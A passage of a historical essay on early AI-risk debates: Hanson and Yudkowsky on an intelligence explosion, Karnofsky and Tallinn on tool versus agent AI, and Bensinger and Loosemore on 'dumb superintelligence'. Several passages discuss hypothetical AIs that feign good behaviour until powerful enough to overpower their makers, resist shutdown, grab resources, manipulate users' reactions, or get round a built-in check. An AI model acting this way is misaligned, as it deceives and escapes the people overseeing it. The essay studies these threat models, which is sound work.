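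Muehlhauser and Wang differed most over whether a capable machine must have a final goal in Muehlhauser's sense. A machine with only a shifting collection of goals, and no fixed one by which to judge changes to the rest, may have nothing lasting to protect. Muehlhauser gave a reason why a machine with a final goal would keep it, but not why every capable machine would have one. Wang's alternative is not obviously safer, though. A machine might learn what its teachers want without wanting it too. And if its first goals can lose their influence as it gains experience, so can its teachers' lessons. Wang accepted that even careful control of a machine's experience could not guarantee safety.

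Some readers took the comparison with children as a warning. One wrote that people are terrible at educating children, who routinely grow up to be awful. Another replied that most grow up to be average and very few resemble Genghis Khan. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

### Hanson and the box in the basement

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had worked as an AI researcher for nine years. He and Yudkowsky argued about the intelligence explosion in 2008 on a blog they shared, and again on 29 June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. In *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2011) debated whether whoever first set off such an explosion would soon control a larger share of the world than the first farmers and industrialists had.

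Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", a machine built by a small team with a few crucial insights, perhaps ten, that no one had yet. It would absorb what people already knew from the internet and then improve itself. Neurons fire about 200 times a second, while the laptop he held up ran at two billion cycles a second. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds. He also pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains have almost the same areas as ours but who play no part in the economy, as evidence that a fairly small change in design had let one species far surpass all the others.

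Hanson replied that minds are powerful mainly because of what they contain. New York is badly laid out in many ways, but few people would leave it for a better-planned city in an empty desert, because New York already has the people and everything they do. In the same way, an isolated machine with a better design would start far behind a world full of accumulated knowledge. Hanson cited Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify itself. Its progress petered out, which Lenat attributed to a lack of knowledge. Yudkowsky countered that Lenat had since spent years adding knowledge to another program, Cyc, and it had not begun to improve rapidly either.

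Hanson thought humans had pulled ahead of chimpanzees because language let them accumulate culture, which chimpanzees could not copy. He expected competing AI teams to copy one another, because even secretive companies lose secrets when employees leave, and most innovation comes from many small improvements made in different places. He agreed that growth could become very fast, but argued that what mattered was how fast one project grew compared with everyone else. If a machine took a year to become superintelligent while the world economy doubled every month, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in that time.

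Hanson allowed one exception. If engineers learned to copy a human brain into a computer, an almost correct copy might be useless, while a correct one might be as capable as a person. If computing was cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run a great many copies at once. Hanson thought this unlikely. He also gave Yudkowsky's scenario only a small chance, but thought somebody ought to work on it. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more undecided. When the Institute released the exchange as a free e-book, a writer at the economics site Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson on gradual change but was surprised that he found superintelligence plausible at all.

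During the debate, Hanson said that most senior AI researchers shared his doubts, and cited their professional association's panel, which had rejected the explosion scenario. Yudkowsky said he would like to see a poll, since he could name researchers on his side too. The same year, Alexander Kruel, the LessWrong member who had questioned the Institute's case in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, sent AI researchers a questionnaire about the risk.

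### If no machine gets far ahead

Hanson's picture makes it less important to capture people's intentions exactly. If many firms sell AI systems and none of the systems can overpower the rest, a badly specified goal causes limited damage, and the makers can correct it. At Jane Street, Hanson said that most software is "socially compliant" and that he would not buy a program that occasionally smashed things like a wild chimpanzee. But customers can reject only the faults they see, and they would see none in a machine that behaved well because it was still too weak to gain by doing otherwise. Yudkowsky had warned Hibbard about such machines in 2003.

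Hanson and Yudkowsky had discussed what might restrain such machines in their 2008 exchange, which Kaj Sotala summarised for the e-book. Yudkowsky argued that even if no single AI pulled ahead, AIs as a group might leave humans behind and find it profitable to eliminate them. Hanson answered that large groups depend on institutions to keep the peace. He thought AIs would need these institutions among themselves and would find it hard to exterminate humans without damaging the institutions too. Yudkowsky thought much human cooperation came from honour and shared morality, which AIs might lack. Hanson replied that this was true of small groups, but institutions could hold a large society together even if its members were selfish.

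Trade might also give AIs a reason to keep people around. Suppose a machine can make 1,000 chips or write 1,000 reports in an hour, while a person can make one chip or write ten reports. Although the machine is better at both, writing ten reports itself means making ten fewer chips, so it gains by giving a person five chips to write them. The person gains too, because they could have made only one chip in that time. Economists call this comparative advantage. When a LessWrong commenter raised it in the discussion of Goertzel's post, others replied that the argument covers only the choice between trading with people and ignoring them. If the machine could use the land and energy that support one person to make 100 chips an hour, it would gain far more by taking those resources than by trading.

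Whether machines could take people's property depends on whether the institutions that protect AIs from one another also protect people. If they do, the makers can make some mistakes in a machine's goal without endangering people, who would otherwise be safe only if the machines cared about them. Yudkowsky noted at the end of the Jane Street debate that he and Hanson had not discussed whether an intelligence explosion shared by many machines would be good for humans, the one group whose brains nobody could upgrade.

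## The proposal to build tools instead of agents, 2011 to 2012

Goertzel, Wang and Hanson all assumed that an advanced AI would act in the world, but Karnofsky questioned this. On 10 May 2011 he phoned Tallinn to ask whether the Institute's work was likely to be useful. He said that if engineers could build a computer that predicted the results of different actions, they could have it report its predictions and leave people to act. Karnofsky and Tallinn continued the argument by email until 24 June, then published the exchange.

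Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, joined the call. He doubted that "friendly" and "unfriendly" would describe any real AI, and he thought a company like Google or Facebook might soon discover something that changed everyone's idea of intelligent systems. Tallinn thought neuroscientists and AI start-ups were more likely to make such a discovery, with Google a possible exception. Both guesses have held up fairly well. In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and start-ups such as OpenAI built the best-known systems that use it.

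### The Google Maps AGI

Tallinn first objected that a machine might do harm just by working out its answer, for example by turning the whole planet into computing hardware. Karnofsky replied that computers had overtaken people at arithmetic almost overnight without rewriting their own code. He thought the same could happen with prediction once researchers understood how the brain turns data into predictions and ran the same procedure on much better hardware.

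Karnofsky compared such a tool to Google Maps. A driver asks for a route and can ask for another if it uses a road they dislike, but the program never drives the car. Tallinn had cited Yudkowsky's story about the mother in the burning building as a warning about badly worded questions. Karnofsky thought the warning applied to machines that bring about outcomes, whereas his tool would only describe them.

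On 18 May he wrote the idea out as a few lines of pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program, and called it the "Google Maps AGI". It works like this:

1. `construct_utility_function` takes the user's request and turns it into a utility function, which scores outcomes by how well they match what the user wants.
2. A loop goes through a fixed list of all possible actions.
3. For each action, `prediction_function` works out what would happen, using a fixed set of data larger than any person could absorb.
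4. The utility function gives that outcome a score.
5. If the score beats the best so far, the program stores the action and its score.
6. After the last action, `report` shows the user the winner, broken into steps, with predictions for different times and conditions.

Up to the last line, this is much the same machine that Muehlhauser and Helm feared.

Karnofsky described the first function as "just a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants". He thought only the prediction function had to do anything beyond the abilities of the humans and computers of the day. People understand one another's requests all the time, but no program of 2011 could do so nearly as well. The function also has to assign a number to every possible outcome, which a human listener doesn't do. Someone who hears "find me a cheap cure" gets only a rough idea of what the speaker wants. The Institute's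 writers thought that specifying what the user means completely was the hard part of the whole problem.

His design could tolerate mistakes, though, because a person reads the answer before anyone acts on it. Suppose a mayor asks the program how to prevent road deaths, and its utility function leaves out ambulances and food deliveries. It might give safer junctions a score of 40 and a ban on all vehicles a score of 98. An agent with that function would try to impose the ban. The tool only displays it, and the mayor adds a condition and asks again. The utility function can therefore be quite poor, as long as the user can see what is wrong with the top answer.

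When Karnofsky asked which function worried him, Tallinn chose `prediction_function` and did not challenge the first one. He had already asked what such a program would do with an extremely hard mathematical question, and what would guarantee that searching for the answer had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky answered that anyone who compares several plans has to estimate their consequences without carrying them out. He saw prediction as a formula applied to fixed data, and computers evaluate complicated formulas every day without interfering in the world. Tallinn thought this single function concealed all the potential problems.

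Karnofsky's answer is convincing if somebody has already written the function down, because a longer calculation does not give a program new ways to affect the world. But nobody knew how to write this function, and a program that had to run experiments or find more computers to make good predictions would not fit his description.

### Tallinn's outer loop

Tallinn had a better argument, which applied even if the tool itself was harmless. Someone could connect the tool to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the next action and then carried out that action. In his example, the query was which data to send over the internet to remove as much oxygen as possible from the atmosphere. In Karnofsky's pseudocode, this means replacing `report` with an instruction to carry out the winning action, then repeating the process. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably produce an agent,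 but was not certain that a program limited to sending data could accomplish as much as an able-bodied person with plenty of money.

On 25 May Tallinn explained why people would want to do it. If several groups had such systems, each group would be under pressure to improve its system's predictions, sabotage the others, and reduce the time its system spent idle waiting for a human. He thought the easiest improvement would be to ask the system how to rewrite its own code.

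Karnofsky accepted that rivals would feel this pressure but thought it hardly mattered, because the first unscrupulous owner would ask for superweapons and take over the world without needing to let the machine act for itself. He thought his tool would be enormously dangerous, mainly because of the people who might use it, and that research on Friendly AI would do nothing about them.

He also doubted that the system could easily improve itself. Evolution had shaped human prediction through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, and he thought a machine could not repeat that quickly. The system might be able to cure every disease and still not know how to get better at predicting in general. Tallinn replied that evolution had probably left many easy improvements for a machine to find, because it had worked with poor materials and had selected for the survival of genes instead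 of clear thinking.

In June Tallinn said that Karnofsky's position, as he understood it, required a probability of at least 99 per cent that the first general AI would be a tool of this kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to make another sort of AI. If the three claims are independent, each must be about 99.7 per cent likely for the combination to reach 99 per cent. Tallinn put the combination below 10 per cent and probably below 1 per cent. Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his view, and that anyone can make a prediction look unlikely by splitting it into enough conditions. He thought it was the Institute's scenario that required many doubtful things to be true. He thought it most likely that specialised AI would make the Institute's research obsolete before a general AI existed.

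### The case against a proven design

A year later, Karnofsky (2012) explained to LessWrong's readers in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute to donors. Muehlhauser read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not yet answered in clear writing. He put the argument about tools in the second group.

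Karnofsky first supposed that the Institute had built a vastly intelligent agent and had a formal argument that the agent's goal was Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He thought that if the Institute then switched the agent on, the chance of an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI would bring about was over 90 per cent.

He admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. As an illustration, he quoted a comment by Wei Dai about cryptography, where experts have often proved a scheme secure and later found a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure". Karnofsky added that the designers might formalise their values correctly, but those values might lead to disaster when a machine pursued them to the limit. The goal might also be fine while the machine's model of the world contained an error that showed up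 only after the machine had changed the world a great deal. The Institute's own writers believed that a small error in a goal could be catastrophic, and Karnofsky pointed out that this was also a reason to distrust their plan. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

He thought tools offered a way to test things. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can choose to build the tool. IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have displayed its best candidate answers with their scores.

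Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an "oracle", which the Institute's writers usually pictured as an agent locked in a box. A tool would have no wish to escape, or even to be helpful, and so no motive to trick anyone. It might misread a question and rank the wrong answer first, but it would not hide the mistake. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting some. If people used it to improve itself, they could set the process to stop after a set number of rounds. They could also use it to study Friendly AI, or to see what a proposed goal would lead to before giving an agent that goal.

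Another of his objections bears more directly on whether a capable machine would do what people meant. He gave a probability of over 90 per cent that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or make no sense. One reason was that programmers often had no separate tests for intelligence and helpfulness. As far as he knew, Watson's makers measured its intelligence by comparing its answers with those of a well-informed person, and the makers of Apple's assistant Siri could judge it only by its usefulness. An AI that passed such tests might turn out friendly without separate work on friendliness. But the tests would not detect the machine the Institute feared most, one that behaved well until it was too powerful to stop.

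### Four magical components

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) argued that the proposal sounded safe mainly because Karnofsky had described it in English. A programmer would have to turn "just make suggestions" into mathematics, such as a rule for choosing the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to reality.

Yudkowsky first attacked the idea of checking every action. Even Google Maps has too many possible routes to check them all, so it needs a method for finding good ones quickly. Harder problems need much cleverer methods. He recalled that it took about 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. People managed this by inventing new algorithms, since nobody can find such solutions with the brain's ordinary planning ability. A machine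 that outdid humanity at problems like this would have to do original research and write its own programs, not just run human prediction on faster hardware.

Yudkowsky then listed four "magical" components in Karnofsky's design, meaning parts that nobody had yet explained how to build. The first works out what the user wants. The second models the world well enough to predict the effects of actions. The third is a planner that finds good actions without trying them all, and the fourth explains the chosen plan to the user.

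He had most to say about the explanation. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If an AI recommended a DNA sequence that would produce a cure for cancer, people could not check that the resulting protein would fold as predicted. They would have to take the answer on faith, but Karnofsky's safeguard depends on people being able to judge it.

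The designers might therefore require answers that people can understand. Yudkowsky replied with an example from a LessWrong commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that there is no cure, that the patient will soon die, and that the report is 99.999 per cent reliable. It has predicted that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which would end the disease at no cost and make the prediction of death come true. If the machine were scored on the final outcome instead of accuracy, it might tell the patient something false to produce a result it rated highly. If it were scored on the patient's happiness, it might talk the patient into taking drugs.

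This machine models the patient well enough to predict a suicide, but it goes wrong by treating its own report as another action to choose for its effects. Karnofsky's pseudocode avoids this by selecting a plan before `report` displays it. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a LessWrong discussion, includes a similar defence, that a tool's designers would separate choosing an answer from choosing how to present it, so the program would never pick its words for the reaction they caused.

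Yudkowsky thought this separation would be hard to maintain. In the comments on his reply, he gave the example of two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. Every plan has an enormous number of effects, and no user has time to read them all, so the program has to select which to report. Unless it has information that people value music, it may leave out the loss, and a user who never sees the omission can't correct it. The component that explains plans therefore depends on the one that models what people want.

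*Tools versus agents*, another LessWrong post, considers a tool that lists several plans while anticipating how people will react to the list. Such a tool might end up offering a single plan so seductive that nobody could refuse it. But the post also gives an example where human review obviously helps. If a plan begins with instructions to kill one person after another, a person reading it would stop, whereas an agent could start carrying it out. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) describes how Tallinn's outer loop could arise without a reckless programmer. A tool looking for the most efficient plan may recommend that its owner let it act, because the tool itself is one of the owner's best resources.

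### Learning by testing

Yudkowsky also questioned the figure of over 90 per cent. He did not think a proof alone would make an AI safe, since most provably stable goals would still lead it to kill everyone. He thought most of the work was in finding the right thing to prove. But he regarded this as a finite problem because the human brain has finite complexity. He wrote that human wishes have hidden complexity, but not "unlearnable complexity". He would be fairly relaxed about the result if humanity had two hundred years and no penalty for wrong guesses.

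Yudkowsky and Karnofsky agreed more on this point than either suggested. Both thought people could probably find a good goal if they could keep trying and correct their mistakes. Karnofsky believed tools would give them that chance. Yudkowsky expected that people would have to get the first superintelligence right without that chance, and that a tool powerful enough to help would already pose many of the same problems.

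Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more precise with AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. A program could calculate AIXI's best plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about it. People would adjust the goal until the plan looked safe, then carry out the plan by other means. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI could not represent the kind of goal Karnofsky meant, because its formula scores only the agent's own inputs, and nothing in its models of the world marks which part stands for a person or a house.

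Karnofsky replied that Google Maps also gets limited data and calculates in ways he couldn't follow, yet its makers had given it a display that anyone could understand. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in a million-dollar contest to predict how Netflix users would rate films, which blended 107 algorithms. He thought it would be much harder to find out why it recommended anything. He expected that keeping even parts of his own AI understandable to its programmers might take 30 per cent of the total effort.

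Amodei was less worried about systems that nobody could interpret. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he described a visual system that Google might build within 10 or 20 years by statistical learning. He doubted that an AI with such a component would necessarily be dangerous, since the AI might well understand the component's limitations. Yudkowsky was mostly content to put a learned vision system inside a Friendly AI, as long as the system only formed beliefs about the world. Learned parts that chose actions made him more nervous, especially if they could change the AI itself. His distinction resembled Karnofsky's between tools and agents, though he would not have used those terms.

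### Assistants first, then agents

Karnofsky gave up much of his argument within four years. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled guessing that AI experts ignored the Institute because they had a good counterargument, possibly the difference between tools and agents. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, he saw no AI researchers using that argument against it. He came to think that there was no established field of experts on these risks.

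He gave his technical reasons in a longer essay, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Reinforcement learning looked like a way to build an effective agent faster than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made it very hard to see how a program reached its answers. He still thought tools had some potential but saw a greater risk that the approach would be infeasible.

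The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that tools would lose to agents for two reasons, the first of them economic. In an invented example, a trading decision takes 20 seconds, half for a computer's analysis and half for a person's approval. Making the computer a hundred times faster cuts the total only to 10.1 seconds. Removing the person as well cuts it to 0.1 seconds. The better the machine gets, the more its owner gains by removing people. People may also stop being useful as a check. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, people at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human mistakes were increasingly the cause of losses.

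Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself, which exposed it to positions that no human game had reached. An agent can also do anything a tool can, since it can choose only to answer questions. It should therefore perform at least as well, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

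The economic argument has held up better than the argument about intelligence. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned its very general abilities by predicting text from a fixed collection, without choosing its data or acting on the world. By Gwern's definition it was a tool. But Gwern was struck by how well it could imitate agents, which it had learned to do from text written by people with goals and plans. Karnofsky had assumed that a program would contain no agent unless somebody added one, and GPT-3's ability to imitate agents was a reason to doubt that assumption.

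West (2023) asked in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* which side had been right. At the time, assistants such as ChatGPT mostly answered questions and left the rest to their users. JP Addison replied that both sides had been fairly wrong, because the systems were far more general than the tool camp had expected and yet "extremely non-agentic". Daniel Kokotajlo thought agents were still the default, and said he would count himself very wrong if the leading systems were still basically autocomplete in five years without people having coordinated to prevent agents. Within those five years, and well before the end of 2026, AI companies were selling agents that carried out long software tasks without a person approving each step.

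Karnofsky was therefore right that tools would come before agents, and the Institute's writers had given him little credit for predicting a stage in which people would use general AI mainly by asking it questions. But he was wrong about how long people would wait before letting AI act. In June 2011 he had told Tallinn that people don't connect software to something that can act until they are very confident that it is safe. One of West's commenters observed that when a lab didn't connect its model to the outside world, people on the internet soon did it themselves. The labs also made agents because their users wanted them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote.

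Tallinn had predicted something close to this, although the loop he called "trivial" was only part of the work. Another commenter noted that testers had to coax GPT-4 into taking fairly basic initiative, and developers later trained models specifically to act. Competition may not be the whole explanation either. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, said in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that some developers don't want to slow down at all, because they don't believe in the risks or are willing to accept them.

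The function that Karnofsky had skimmed over turned out to be much easier to build than the Institute's writers had expected, at least for everyday requests. A commenter on the same LessWrong question, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, wrote that getting an agent built on a language model to follow its user's intent was, with some caveats, about as hard as stating that intent in plain English.

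## The quarrel over "dumb superintelligence", 2012 to 2015

In November 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote on the *New Yorker*'s website that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal reward. Richard Loosemore replied in *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence*, an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a futurist think tank. Loosemore taught at Wells College, had trained in physics, AI and cognitive psychology, and was developing his own AI systems. He had written a chapter with Goertzel arguing that an intelligence explosion was probable, but he objected that the machine Marcus described could not be a superintelligence.

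Suppose the machine announces its plan, and everyone on Earth tells it that a drip would not make them happy and begs it to stop. To go ahead in the belief that it is making them happy, it has to overlook their protests and much of human literature, where people are often unsure what happiness is, change their minds about it, or don't want too much of it. Loosemore thought a machine this confused would be confused about other things too. It might not realise that a million amps would fry its circuits, or know which end of a weapon to point at its enemy.

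The objection is strongest for the skills the machine would need to defeat humanity. It would have to predict what people will believe, when they will become suspicious and how they might try to switch it off. These judgements are subtle, much like judging that people would hate the drip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it must get 20 of them right. Its chance of success is about one in a million if it is right half the time, and about 82 per cent if it is right 99 per cent of the time. But a machine that accurate is also 99 per cent likely to be right about the drip. The calculation assumes that the machine is equally good at every subject, and real abilities are less even. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without knowing what a person was. But it could not deceive people, and a machine with that skill would probably know what they would object to.

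Loosemore also argued that such a machine could not have developed. It would have started out weak and had to learn about the world to become powerful, which it would never have managed if it had always interpreted things in such a twisted way. Hibbard had made a similar complaint in 2006 about a machine that could control the galaxy but not tell a smiley from a human face.

### The seed and the genie

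Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor who later joined MIRI's staff, answered in September 2013 in the essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. In its opening story, a man summons a superintelligence, wishes for it to fulfil his values, and ends up in a heap of ashes. He reasons that a superintelligence can't be too stupid to understand him or too weak to help him, and that nobody built this one to hate him, so the disaster is impossible. He overlooks the possibility that the machine understands his wish but has no interest in granting it.

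Bensinger therefore agreed with Loosemore about what the machine would know. He expected a superintelligence to understand a wish better than the person who made it. But programmers would still have to connect that understanding to the machine's goal, and he compared three ways to do so:

- They could build a machine that follows the real meaning of people's instructions, then tell it to satisfy their preferences.
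- They could build a machine that works out people's preferences and satisfies them without being told to.
- They could work out the preferences themselves and write them into the machine.

Following instructions sounds easiest, because the machine would do most of the work. Bensinger listed seven difficulties with it:

1. Programmers have to write the ability to understand into the seed AI. They can't just tell it to start understanding them, because it might not understand that instruction.
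2. "Meaning" may be ten thousand separate problems, since brains may encode different kinds of content in very different ways.
3. To interpret what people say about their values, the machine may already need a detailed account of how those values work.
4. Even if it doesn't, meaning could be harder to capture than preferences are. Language evolved recently, so it may be more of a patchwork than values are, vary more from person to person, or depend more on culture.
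5. Even if meaning is easier to capture, it could still be extremely hard. No simple list of conditions says exactly what a sentence means.
6. A machine that understands an instruction may still carry it out badly. People leave much of a request unspoken, and a machine that doesn't care about human values may get that part wrong or give it too little weight.
7. Nobody can ask a superintelligence how to write the program it will grow from.

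The points about meaning are mostly possibilities, and Bensinger presented them that way. He wanted to show that an AI's grasp of language was not obviously the right thing to work on, and that nobody had solved it. His argument depends much more on his last point, the difference between the seed that people write and the superintelligence it becomes. Loosemore's critics and defenders often blurred this difference by speaking of "the AI" as a single thing throughout its life.

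Suppose programmers define happiness by the brain chemistry of their day and put that definition into a seed AI. Years later the machine understands happiness far better than they did and could easily write a better definition. But it still judges whether to adopt the new definition by how well the change would serve the old one. Its makers needed its advice when they wrote the seed, and they could not have had it then because "time doesn't work that way," as Bensinger put it.

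The programmers might plan for this by telling the seed to replace its values with Friendly ones once it is intelligent enough to understand them. But they have to write that instruction in code too, including criteria for recognising Friendliness. If one of the criteria is slightly wrong, the machine will change itself into something slightly different from what they wanted, which Bensinger thought could be enough to lose everything. He wrote that "the clever hack that makes further Friendliness research unnecessary is Friendliness", because programmers who found code that reliably made the machine care about their true intentions would already have solved the problem.

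He gave three reasons to expect general AI before anyone solved Friendliness. First, far more people were working on AI. Second, intelligence is useful for almost any goal, so people invest in it, and a machine with a faulty goal would have a reason to preserve its intelligence but not its good values. Third, intelligence can improve gradually, because a machine can learn from whether its predictions come true, but it has no such test for its answers to ethical dilemmas. An AI could therefore learn to program better AIs long before it was a good moral philosopher. He pointed out that many people can write software, but none can work out exactly what humanity would want.

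This answers Loosemore's argument about development, because a machine must be good at improving itself to become powerful, and it can be good at that even with a bad goal. A commenter on the essay gave the example of a machine with a reward button, much like Dewey's cleaning robot. As it approaches human ability, it has a reason to assure its makers that the button has made it moral, just as their theory predicted. Once it can overpower them, it turns all the matter it can reach into reward circuitry, and none of this requires it to misunderstand anyone.

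Another reader wondered whether people could ask a superintelligence for help after all if they kept it in a box. The reader imagined a kilometre-wide cube outside the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the machine would design a Friendly AI. Someone objected that if people can trust its design, the machine must already be Friendly. The reply was that people need only check the design. That works for some problems, such as factoring, where finding two numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes a while by hand but checking 83 × 97 is quick. Nobody knew of a comparable test for a proposed superintelligence.

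### What the genie cares about

The machine Bensinger describes faithfully pursues the function its programmers wrote, and treats what they meant by it as just one more fact about people. The failure is therefore in the specification. His title is easy to misread as describing a machine that understands an order and ignores it.

The genie comparison makes this harder to see, since genies grant spoken wishes. One LessWrong reader pointed out that in the usual paperclip story, a programmer writes a poor formula for making paperclips, believes it is safe and builds it into the machine, which never receives an order in English to interpret. Another reader still thought the essay's title misleading long afterwards. In 2023, Matthew Barnett's reading of the essay became part of a dispute over what the early writers had claimed.

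Bensinger had also argued about goals with Kruel, who doubted that a machine would work if its goal was too vague for it to tell success from failure. Bensinger used "goal" to mean whatever outcomes a system tends to produce, and he answered that people are tempted to imagine a goal as a complicated object that programmers must build into the machine. One reader tested Bensinger's definition by imagining two machines that paint things blue. Someone then adds a button that alters human brains so that everything looks blue. One machine presses it and stops painting, while the other carries on. The first was evidently trying to make things look blue to people. Before the button was added, nobody could have told the two machines apart by watching them.

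The reader thought this made the definition too loose. If a goal is whatever a system brings about, then a volcano has goals. The looseness also matters to the quarrel with Loosemore, because on Bensinger's definition a machine can't fail to pursue its goal, since whatever it consistently does reveals what the goal was. By "goal", Loosemore meant something more like a stated aim, such as making people happy, which a machine can pursue badly.

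### Loosemore's protest

Loosemore complained in the comments that Bensinger had answered an argument Loosemore had not made. He had only wanted to show that other people's scenario was incoherent. It required, he said, a machine clever enough to outwit the whole human race, yet unable to see that a plan every human opposes does not count as making them happy. Anyone who believed both could be true of one machine, he argued, had to explain how. He denied having argued that a machine too stupid to understand "be friendly" would be too stupid to be dangerous, or having proposed that people simply tell an AI in English to make them happy.

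The distinction is real but narrow. His original article said in summary that dumb AIs are not an existential threat, which is close to the argument he disowned. But he was attacking the idea of a machine that has the goal of making people happy and fails through bad reasoning, while Bensinger was defending the idea of a machine that never had that goal.

In the discussion, Yudkowsky called Loosemore a "Known Permanent Idiot", and readers voted Loosemore's comments down until the site collapsed them. One reader who disapproved of the insult read the longer exchange on Bensinger's own blog and concluded that Loosemore kept restating his position without engaging with Bensinger's. Loosemore replied that his article was the subject of the debate, so he had no reason to discuss something that was not in it.

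Loosemore produced a clearer version of his argument, in which an AI tells its programmers that it wants to bring about a certain class of results, X, and describes them in detail. The programmers confirm that its code fits the description. Later, the code recommends an action that violates every feature of X, and the AI carries it out anyway.

In the same reader's retelling, the AI's goal was really Z, which had called for the same actions as X until then. When the AI described its goal as X, it may have been lying, not yet intelligent enough to describe the goal well, or simplifying because a full account would have taken days. Behavior that makes no sense if the machine wants X is "perfectly, terrifyingly coherent" if it wants Z.

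Another commenter explained how a machine could seem to change like this without any fault in its reasoning. In the commenter's example, a robot's goal is to fetch a guarded banana as quickly as possible. While it has few abilities, it plans to talk the guards into handing the banana over, or to buy it. If it gets better at planning, it slips past them unseen. If someone gives it a plasma cannon, it shoots them. A person who had heard only the early plans might think the robot wanted to get the banana honestly, but honesty was never part of its goal.

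Loosemore thought the code for a well-made goal X would include a safeguard, an instruction to compare each planned action with the verbal description of X and to shut down for repair if they didn't match. A commenter doubted that anyone could write this, because it takes human judgement to recognise the differences that matter to humans. If the check is too strict, the machine will shut down whenever it tries anything new, and if it is too lax, the machine may miss the one difference its makers care about. The machine might also decide that its code defines X, in which case no plan the code produces could fail the check.

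When someone objected that the machine would find a way around the check, Loosemore answered that the check was part of X, not a separate safety device, so a machine that had X as its goal would therefore make the check. This is right, and it shows how little the two sides disagreed. He was describing how a machine would behave if it had the right goal. His critics said that giving it that goal was the hard part. Loosemore replied that he had only accepted the terms of a scenario that others had set.

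### The doctrine of logical infallibility

In 2014 Loosemore took the argument to a symposium on safe motivation organised by AAAI, the main professional association for AI researchers. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014), he gave mocking names to three well-known examples. The Maverick Nanny is the machine with the drips, and the Smiley Tiling Berserker is Yudkowsky's machine that fills the galaxy with smiley faces. The Gobbling Psychopath is Omohundro's machine, which resists being switched off and takes whatever resources it can.

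He had some reason to think the Institute's writers were describing a well-meaning machine. He quoted an FAQ in which Muehlhauser warned that a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence" could still go badly wrong, perhaps by rewiring people so that they were happiest sitting in jars. Taken literally, that phrase describes a machine that wants to help people but is mistaken about how. But in the same sentence, Muehlhauser attributed the failure to consequences of the machine's "decision criteria" that its designers had not foreseen. If those criteria are the machine's goal, it is following them correctly, and calling it benevolent only describes what the designers hoped for.

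Loosemore traced all three monsters to a type of design he called "Canonical Logical AI". Such an AI stores its knowledge as symbols that each stand for something in the world, combines the symbols into statements with degrees of truth, and reasons from those statements by fixed rules. A separate part holds its goals as statements of the same kind, breaks them into smaller steps, and chooses whichever option has the highest expected utility.

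Loosemore argued that people who imagine such machines also give them a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". The machine may be unsure about many things and attach a probability to each conclusion, but once it has reached a conclusion, no evidence that the conclusion is absurd will make it question its reasoning. He imagines the programmers telling the Nanny that its reasoning can make mistakes and that its plan for the drips is an obvious mistake, and the scenario works only if the Nanny answers "I don't care".

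A superintelligence would have many reasons to doubt itself. Some of its abstract symbols would not clearly refer to anything. New information could overturn its beliefs, and its probabilities could be wrong. Changes to its reasoning software might have unexpected effects. It would also have to cut long searches short, so its answer could depend on where it stopped. The machine would know all this and yet act as if its conclusions could not be wrong. Loosemore called this a fundamental contradiction in the design, and thought the machine would notice it at once and rebuild itself to be safe. He concluded that even the worst design of this type would never become one of the three monsters.

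He also attacked Yudkowsky's claim that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved of its code. Loosemore asked why a machine that is supposed to ask its programmers before it acts would rewire them before asking. He argued as if the code forbade every action the programmers had not already approved, which would rule out the rewiring. But Yudkowsky's example was about code that only gives the machine points for their approval, and rewiring them may be the easiest way to get those points.

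### Many weak constraints

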